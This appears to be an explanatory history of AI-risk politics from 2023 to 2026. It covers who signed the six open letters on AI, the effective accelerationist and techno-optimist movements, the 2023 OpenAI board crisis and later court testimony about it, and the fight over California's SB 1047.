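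In 2023 Bengio wrote that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency at all, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to try to build it. In October 2026 he urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading labs. He and Hinton also joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack. By then LeCun had left Meta to build the kind of system he had been recommending. Alexander writes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried.

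## Who signed the open letters of 2023 to 2025

Hinton and Bengio explained their fears at length, but most worried researchers went public only by signing a text that somebody else had written. Six such texts appeared between March 2023 and October 2025. Each asked for something different, and a change in the request could attract some people and drive others away, so a signature is not a reliable guide to which camp someone belonged to.

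### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In an open letter on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Its staff had drafted the letter with advice from Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. Labs could continue other research and keep selling their existing products. Over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed by the end of the month, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The Decoder named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of language models, among the signatories. In the first days, IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI* reported that a few people from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft had signed, but nobody from OpenAI.

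People stayed off the list for incompatible reasons:

- Andrew Ng thought AGI was 30 to 50 years away and saw no point in a six-month pause. LeCun compared it to "inventing the seat-belt before the car", according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4*.
- Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Hinton was avoiding criticism of any company while he worked for Google. Both details come from Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).
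- Yudkowsky was glad that others were signing, as *On the FLI open letter* records, but he wanted governments to ban frontier development outright.
- A researcher at the University of California, Irvine, who had spent years studying how to interpret language models, told Murray that the letter neglected concrete dangers. He worried that people would rely on models that seemed more dependable than they were.

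Anyone who counted these people as opponents of the safety camp would put Yudkowsky and Hinton on the same side as LeCun.

Ten weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit run by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of the three leading labs, all signed. So did Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky and hundreds of other scientists and experts, according to Time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The Decoder's *AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* pointed out that LeCun and Marcus had not signed either.

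The sentence doesn't mention a probability, a deadline or anyone who has to act. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it comfortably, since 1% of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. A chief executive could sign it and start training a successor to GPT-4 the same day without breaking any promise. The pause letter wouldn't have required most of its signers to give up anything either, because they didn't train large models. Altman would have had to give up six months' work while his competitors might have carried on.

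The signatures of the lab heads still had some value, because these executives had said in public that their own industry might cause human extinction, and lawmakers could quote them. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously, so that a worried researcher would know that others were worried and feel less exposed. A bland sentence suits that purpose well, but it is a bad guide to what any of the signers would accept in practice.

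### Why experts signed the pause letter

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears.

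Some signers barely agreed with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued it as the first statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong, but saw that the famous names would attract attention. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

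The signatories hoped to influence companies, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since no company wants to slow down alone. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to influence regulators and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Others mainly wanted the public to pay attention.

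Their own worries included false information, fraud with cloned voices, lost jobs, the growing power of a few companies, and badly paid data labelers in poor countries. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors listed several of the same concerns when they attacked the letter, so some signers had much the same priorities as its critics in AI ethics. A few did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

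Struckman and Kupiec's study refutes the assumption that everyone who signed feared extinction. It can't be used to calculate what share of all the signers did, because only about a quarter of the emails got a reply and the researchers had made a special effort to reach signers at MIT.

At least five of the people who took part in the study had also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) by the day after its launch: Andrew Barto, Phillip Isola, Steve Petersen, Benjamin Rosman and Alessandro Saffiotti. Isola had told Struckman that he was most worried about countries turning AI into weapons. The statement was compatible with this concern because it didn't specify how AI might cause human extinction.

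### Openness and the right to warn

The next dispute was about open weights, the practice of publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it. People who feared misuse wanted to limit this, because a developer can't recall a model once others have copied it. In the autumn of 2023 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised a statement for the other side. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) places the statement in the same week as President Biden's executive order on AI and Britain's AI safety summit.

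Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* asked governments to embrace openness, transparency and broad access as "a global priority", the phrase the extinction statement had used. Its signers granted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones, and that outside scrutiny made technology safer. They called it naive at best to think that only tight company control could protect people from large-scale harm.

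The list has 1,821 signatures. LeCun and Ng signed, as did Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, all known for work on bias and accountability. None of the first 82 signers listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic as an employer. Several listed Meta or the French company Mistral, which both gave away models of their own, and one listed the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ng charged that closed labs had a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger, but Meta and Mistral had a commercial reason to play it down. The statement was vague about when a developer should keep a model private, which is the hardest question, and its signers admitted that they disagreed about it.

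In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish critics financially
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
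- not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information after other routes have failed

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter from outside the companies.

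This is by far the shortest of the six lists but probably the most informative about how strongly its signers felt. Some of them feared retaliation, whereas a professor risked little by signing the pause letter. Among other things, the signers asked companies to stop using former employees' financial interests to keep them quiet. The letter listed dangers ranging from inequality to extinction, but the signers didn't ask anyone to slow down. The letter is better evidence of how much they distrusted their employers than of when they expected superintelligence or what they wanted done about it.

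### A broader coalition in 2025

The organisers of both 2025 texts sought signers from well beyond computer science. On 22 September Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. Its signers urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what nobody may do with AI or let AI do, with a way to enforce the ban. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a Berkeley research centre founded by Russell ran the campaign. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) listed over 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories at the launch, and the figures later passed 300 and 90.

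The call left the choice of red lines to governments. The organisers offered examples, such as AI control of nuclear launches, mass surveillance and chatbots that pose as humans, but did not ask signers to endorse any. Kate Crawford, a prominent critic of the AI industry's social effects, could therefore sign alongside Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, but senior staff at the labs did, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, a Chinese company that trains large models, signed as an organisation.

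A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that somebody could build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported doing so. More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but also people who had been nowhere near the debate in 2023:

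- Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck
- Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been the highest-ranking American officer
- the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI
- Prince Harry and his wife Meghan

The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* helped make it possible for Bannon and Rice to sign for different reasons. It lists concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to lost liberty and dignity, threats to national security, and extinction. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, and no safety research could remove the moral objection.

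The signers didn't agree on what they had asked for, either. The institute's headline was about a prohibition, but Russell said the request was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, made the most serious objection. He argued that enforcing such a rule would require a global authority with alarming power, and he couldn't see how existing research could continue until somebody had proved superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz (2025) recounts the exchange in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the text had simply been a call never to build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because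 he had taken the conditions for a concession to people like Ball. Max Tegmark replied that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws were far easier to enforce.

Ball was right that the statement didn't name anyone to judge whether scientists agreed or to stop a lab that went ahead. But the list of signatories could be so broad only because the statement left those questions open. If it had called for a treaty and an inspectorate, it would probably have lost Bannon or Rice, and perhaps both.

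### Eleven people and six texts

The table covers eleven well-known people and the six texts. "No" marks people who publicly declined or whom reporters named as absent. A dash means that neither organisers nor reporters singled the person out as a signer, which for people this famous usually means that they didn't sign. Only current and former employees of AI companies could sign the 2024 letter.

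| | Pause (March 2023) | Extinction (May 2023) | Openness (October 2023) | Right to Warn (June 2024) | Red lines (September 2025) | Superintelligence (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | – | Endorsed | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | – | Endorsed | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Yes | – | Endorsed | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
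| Sam Altman | No | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Demis Hassabis | No | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Gary Marcus | Yes | No | – | – | Yes | – |
| Audrey Tang | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Joy Buolamwini | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Andrew Ng | No | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Yann LeCun | No | No | Yes | – | – | – |

The safety camp is easy to see in the first four rows. Altman and Hassabis signed only the extinction statement, the one text that called for no action from them. Their absence in 2025 doesn't show that they had stopped worrying, because the request had changed. Amodei, whose record on these texts is similar, signed again in July 2026, when "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools to slow AI development rather than a halt (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

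The openness column includes more than one camp. Buolamwini's common ground with Ng and LeCun was a dislike of a few companies controlling the best models.

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and the security expert Bruce Schneier signed both the extinction statement and the openness statement. A person can consistently think that AI might kill everyone and that secrecy makes this more likely by preventing outsiders from finding faults. Holding both views becomes hard to defend only for a model that a single malicious user could use to cause a catastrophe.

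Marcus is also hard to classify. He did not sign the extinction statement, but he wanted a pause and stricter regulation, which was more restraint than Altman, who had signed it, was asking for at that point. Emad Mostaque signed the pause letter and the extinction statement while he ran Stability AI, even though the company had released a popular image generator for anyone to download. He had left the company by the time he signed the 2025 call for a prohibition.

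### What a list of names leaves out

The number of signatures is uncertain. Readers noticed in the discussion *FLI open letter* that LeCun's name appeared on the pause letter without his consent, and he announced that he disagreed with its premise. The institute said that someone had shared the letter before it was ready and that others had maliciously added names, and it tightened its checks. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 signatures after two months, but a February 2026 copy of the letter's page, kept by Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, shows 33,705. The difference may be signatures that the institute never verified.

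The superintelligence statement had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it soon after the launch. The total later reached 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015, four times the verified total for the pause letter. The count also depends on how hard the organisers campaigned and how long they kept the form open, so the difference doesn't mean that four times as many people were worried.

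A list of signatories also doesn't show how many people were asked to sign. If 300 professors sign, they could be half of the 600 whom the organisers approached or 1% of 30,000. The list doesn't distinguish people who refused from people who never opened the email. Meta's leaders were missing from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, and readers of *Statement on AI extinction*, a forum post about it, asked whether the organisers had fewer contacts at Meta or whether company rules stopped staff from signing. They couldn't tell from the list. Lists can also change after publication. Bill Gates and the congressman Ted Lieu are near the top of the statement's list today but were not among its leading names the day after the launch.

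A signature also doesn't show how strongly someone believes in a text. Koppel, who would give up more powerful AI to avoid a 1% risk, and the person who hadn't finished reading the pause letter each count as one signatory. Opponents often ignore such differences. Mowshowitz, who had refused to sign the pause letter, complained that for years critics had used it to mock anyone who worried about future AI, as if all of them had wanted a pause in 2023.

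It is hardest to find out who was never asked to sign. Before publishing the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry. By 2025 it had recruited clergy, broadcasters and retired officials. Bannon's name on the later list therefore doesn't show that he had changed his mind since 2023. He may have had no opinion then, or he may have held the same opinion but not been invited to sign.

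## Effective accelerationism and techno-optimism organise, 2022 to 2024

None of the six open letters called for building AI faster. The people who wanted that had found each other on Twitter. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, an anonymous user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022, and several readers replied by asking what it was. The name mocked effective altruism. Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, though few people knew that until the end of 2023.

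### From thermodynamics to growth

That July Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the second of them also anonymous, set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.
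2. Living things use up energy, and by copying themselves they use up more. Evolution is a special case of step 1.
3. Intelligence helps living things find resources, so it belongs to the same process.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and markets direct resources to the useful ones. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too, an idea the two writers trace to the philosopher Nick Land, an earlier accelerationist.
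5. By a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Regulation makes companies and technologies more alike, so it slows improvement.
6. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. That includes building non-biological minds, which can spread to the stars.

The word "exponentially" in the first step comes from a real result in statistical physics. A process that releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its exact reverse, where k is a constant of nature. If Q is 10kT, the process is about 22,000 times as likely. But the formula compares a process only with its own reverse. It doesn't rank all possible futures by how much energy they use, because a future's likelihood also depends on how easily matter can reach it. A newspaper can lie in a room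 full of oxygen for a century without burning, although burning would release a lot of heat.

Fisher's theorem is easier to apply to an economy. Suppose half of an economy's output comes from firms that grow by 2% a year and half from firms that grow by 8%. Average growth is 5%, and a year later it is 5.09%, because the faster firms now make up more of the total. If the two rates were 0% and 10%, average growth would rise to 5.24%. More variety brings faster improvement here, but only because the weak firms lose share without harming the others. The theorem doesn't cover the safety camp's fear, which was an experiment that would go wrong for everyone at once.

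### The step from "is" to "ought"

Even if all the physics were right, the last step wouldn't follow. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that we can't derive how things ought to be from how they are without assuming a value. A reader commenting on the *Notes* made the same point with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

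The test in step 6 would also count some catastrophes as successes. An AI that killed everyone and then spread across the galaxy, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, would pass because it would capture far more energy than people do.

Defenders have several answers. The best version of the argument is conditional. In one passage, Jezos and bayeslord argue that anyone who wants life and intelligence to last should want them to find new energy and new kinds of bodies, because a civilisation that stands still will eventually fail. This version openly starts from a value that many people share, and it doesn't depend on the universe having a will. But it leaves open whether building AI as fast as possible is the best way to make intelligence last, which the safety camp had disputed from the start.

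Effective accelerationists respond to the fear of a killer AI by arguing that conscious minds would outcompete "zombie" minds, which are intelligent but not conscious. A commenter in the forum discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* used this argument to defend Verdon against the charge that he doesn't care about consciousness. The defence is fair to Verdon, but nobody knows whether consciousness gives a mind any competitive advantage, and a conscious AI could still kill people.

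Other supporters relied little on the physics. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* quotes it with approval but also praises the movement for its libertarian spirit and its hopes for space. Garry Tan, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that technological optimism was the core of e/acc and that its supporters wanted "human abundance". Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by a writer from the older accelerationist scene, called Tan's post very entertaining. According to the *Notes*, however, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so Tan and Verdon may have wanted quite different futures.

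### Andreessen's economic and political case

Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. In June 2023 he published a 7,000-word essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023) in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. The essay relied on economics and politics rather than thermodynamics.

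He began with the benefits people would lose by slowing AI down. He argued that intelligence improves almost everything people do and that AI would supply more of it, including a patient tutor for every child and an assistant for every scientist. He also expected AI to create jobs, because it would lower prices and people would spend what they saved on other things. That October, Andreessen (2023) made the point much more harshly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them was "a form of murder".

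Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine. The pause letter had exempted most research, though delays to general-purpose models would probably have affected hospitals eventually. The larger problem with the murder charge is that it ignores the lives a pause might save. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, and a six-month pause delayed that day by six months, 30 million more people would die, or about 0.4% of the world's population. If the pause did nothing for safety, no benefit would offset those deaths. But it would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points, and someone who put that chance at 10% might well think it would.

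Andreessen put the chance at zero, so for him no pause could be worth it. He argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that because it isn't alive, "it doesn't have goals" and will no more come to life than a toaster will. But Bostrom's argument had never required AI to be alive. A chess program isn't alive, and it will still take an opponent's queen. Andreessen had a stronger point when he asked, much as Brooks had in 2017, what evidence would show that the fear was wrong, but he didn't offer a test of his own view.

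The second argument was about who gains from regulation. Economists use "Baptists and bootleggers" to describe how Prohibition suited both sincere reformers and the criminals who sold illegal alcohol. Andreessen wrote that the Baptists in AI sincerely fear disaster, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out start-ups and open-source rivals. He thought the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example was the banking reform of 2010, after which the largest American banks grew even larger.

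Andreessen also suspected that people paid to study AI risk were bootleggers themselves. The critic Alan Jacobs replied, in an annotated copy of the essay, that Andreessen gets richer as AI succeeds. Neither accusation settles how dangerous AI is. The point about banks is better because it concerns a rule's effects, regardless of who asked for the rule. A safety test that only Google can afford would help Google. The natural reply is to exempt small developers. California's SB 1047 tested that reply in 2024, and venture capital firms lobbied against the bill.

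His third argument concerned China, whose government he accused of wanting AI only to control people. He called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all and borrowed Ronald Reagan's slogan, "We win, they lose." His argument holds only if the winner can control its AI, which the safety camp doubted. His plan to beat China was also in tension with his wish to remove every barrier to open-source AI, since Chinese companies can download open models too.

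Andreessen accepted one common worry, that AI would help criminals and terrorists, and wanted to address it by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. That November, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a milder alternative built around speeding up defensive technologies first.

The manifesto listed Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among its "patron saints", and Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, as 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* noted. But while the movement's *Notes* look forward to minds that replace the human form, Andreessen insisted that machines work for people and that people will always be their masters. He shared e/acc's enemies, and he named "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as parts of one campaign against technology, although safety and ethics researchers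 had spent much of that spring attacking each other. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published counterarguments, Andreessen blocked him on Twitter, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, a month after the manifesto, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Two of the directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, so many people saw the dispute as a battle between safety and acceleration. In the forum discussion *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, one commenter hoped that the months Altman would need to start a new company might give governments time to regulate. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dates e/acc's arrival in the mainstream to the crisis.

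Most of what has come out since suggests that the dispute was about honesty. Emmett Shear (2023), the interim chief executive, wrote three days after the firing that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety", which does not exclude a general one. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI. According to the company's published summary, the firm blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as the cause. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported.

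OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company mostly supports it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director at the time, had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked several of her claims with the people involved. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

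Murati testified that her complaint was about "Sam creating chaos", not safety, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, then supported his return because she feared the company would fall apart. Her role is hard to explain as part of a fight between two camps, and so is Altman's signing of the extinction statement six months before his removal.

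Safety did matter indirectly. Mira Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). McCauley said the directors doubted their control of the company just as the stakes for safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A director who thinks AI could be catastrophic has more reason than most to dismiss a chief executive she can't believe, even if the two agree about the danger. Altman told the court that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of misunderstandings (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

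The strongest signs of a contest between camps come from the days after Altman's firing, though they don't explain why the board fired him. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would betray its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with the mission. He also testified that Anthropic at first showed "excitement" about merging with OpenAI, according to Rocket Drew, a reporter at The Information.

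The outcome still favoured people who wanted to move fast. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. OpenAI later dissolved her team and its superintelligence alignment team. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, but Musk's case was about whether they had betrayed a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle why the board fired Altman.

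### From Twitter to Washington

Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Verdon was Beff Jezos. He then began to appear on podcasts such as Bankless under his own name, as the head of the AI start-up Extropic. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who also hosted him on a podcast, presented e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to people who distrust technology.

Venture capitalists had better access to politicians. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that when the manifesto came out, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, was already listening to Andreessen, who was about to speak at Schumer's forum on AI. In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz published a "Little Tech" agenda, which asked the government to stop burdening start-ups with rules that only large companies can afford to follow. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* gives the same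 reason for the firm's political programme and repeats the argument about Baptists and bootleggers.

The main sponsor of "Little Tech" managed tens of billions of dollars, but the name was a clever choice. Few voters had an opinion about "decels", e/acc's word for people who want to slow AI development, while many disliked Google and Facebook. The name also appealed to supporters of open-source AI who had never cared for e/acc.

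Both partners endorsed Donald Trump later that month. Andreessen had written that techno-optimists could be left-wing or right-wing, and Tan had called himself a moderate Democrat. AI was only part of the reason. Kris Yotam's wiki cites a New York Times report that Andreessen turned to Trump because of President Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires. Musk endorsed Trump the same month, although he had signed the pause letter and would soon support SB 1047. A 2024 endorsement is therefore poor evidence of someone's AI camp.

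Nobody seems to have measured how many people considered themselves e/acc. Anyone could add the label to a profile, and Studio Dirt quotes a Twitter user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people". In the forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, an opponent described a "smallish group" with some influence on Twitter and few concrete achievements, but noted that Andreessen and LeCun made similar arguments. That seems about right. The movement's influence depended much more on a few rich investors than on its numbers, and a16z later helped fund campaign committees that opposed state AI laws.

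By 2026 the label seems to have mattered less than the policies. On 1 January 2026 a16z re-released a 2023 podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen discuss the manifesto, so the firm hadn't disowned it. But someone who wanted fewer rules for AI companies could now talk about start-ups and China without having to defend claims about the will of the universe.

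## The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. One of its three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement the year before. The investment firms a16z and Y Combinator campaigned against the bill. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," Wiener told Fortune (2024).

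### What the bill required

The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but not the dollar amounts. The cost test mattered because computing gets cheaper. If prices halved, a training run of a size that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million, and the bill would no longer cover it.

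In its final form, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gave developers duties at each stage:

- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol.
- Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. If the risk was unreasonable, they could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and testing.
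- After release, they had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The bill defined a critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or at least $500 million of damage from such a cyberattack. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that, acting with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) denied that the bill was about "Terminator" risks, but the clause on models acting with little oversight describes loss of control in legal terms.

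Under the bill, only the Attorney General could sue a developer for causing such a harm, though victims could still sue under existing law. The penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties were $10 million and then $30 million, on top of any damages.

### The amendments, the votes and the veto

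Wiener weakened the bill on 15 August, after months of complaints from companies and open-source developers. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Calvin on behalf of one of the sponsors, lists the changes. The Attorney General could now seek penalties only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. The amendments dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. Executives no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, which is the ordinary test of negligence in court, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". One change strengthened the bill by requiring companies to publish their protocols and audit reports, with some redactions.

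Opposition grew anyway. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate has 40 members, so at least one of the nine opponents must have voted for the bill in May.

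Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't account for where people used a system, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. But he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

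In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom wanted the bill to go both further and less far. He had a point, because a law that reached small models would have burdened the start-ups that most opponents wanted to protect. Newsom's objection about where people use a system applies well to biased hiring software but much less well to a model that can help design a virus, since that model is dangerous whatever its developer sells it for.

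### Supporters and opponents

Many of the supporters came from the safety camp. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The professors pointed out that companies would assess their own risks and would not need a licence or permission to train a model. In September, over 120 current and former employees of leading labs also backed the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) names among them Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI. Musk also praised the bill.

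Other supporters of the bill had little connection with AI safety. Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several other unions, the National Organization for Women and over 180 artists. Actors had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI copies of performers. The bill didn't address those copies, so SAG-AFTRA's support probably reflected a more general distrust of AI companies.

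OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that federal agencies should handle weapons risks and that differing state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California (OpenAI, 2024). Wiener noted that Sam Altman had recommended a licence for powerful models to the US Senate in 2023, which was stricter than the bill. Altman meant a federal licence, so OpenAI wasn't strictly contradicting him, but Congress was nowhere near passing one. Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to ThePrint.

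Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, called the bill "troubling" and feared it would concentrate the technology in a few big companies. Bengio (2024) answered her in Fortune.

Party loyalty explains little of this. Wiener, Newsom and all the bill's authors were Democrats. So were two of its most influential opponents, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren complained that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs.

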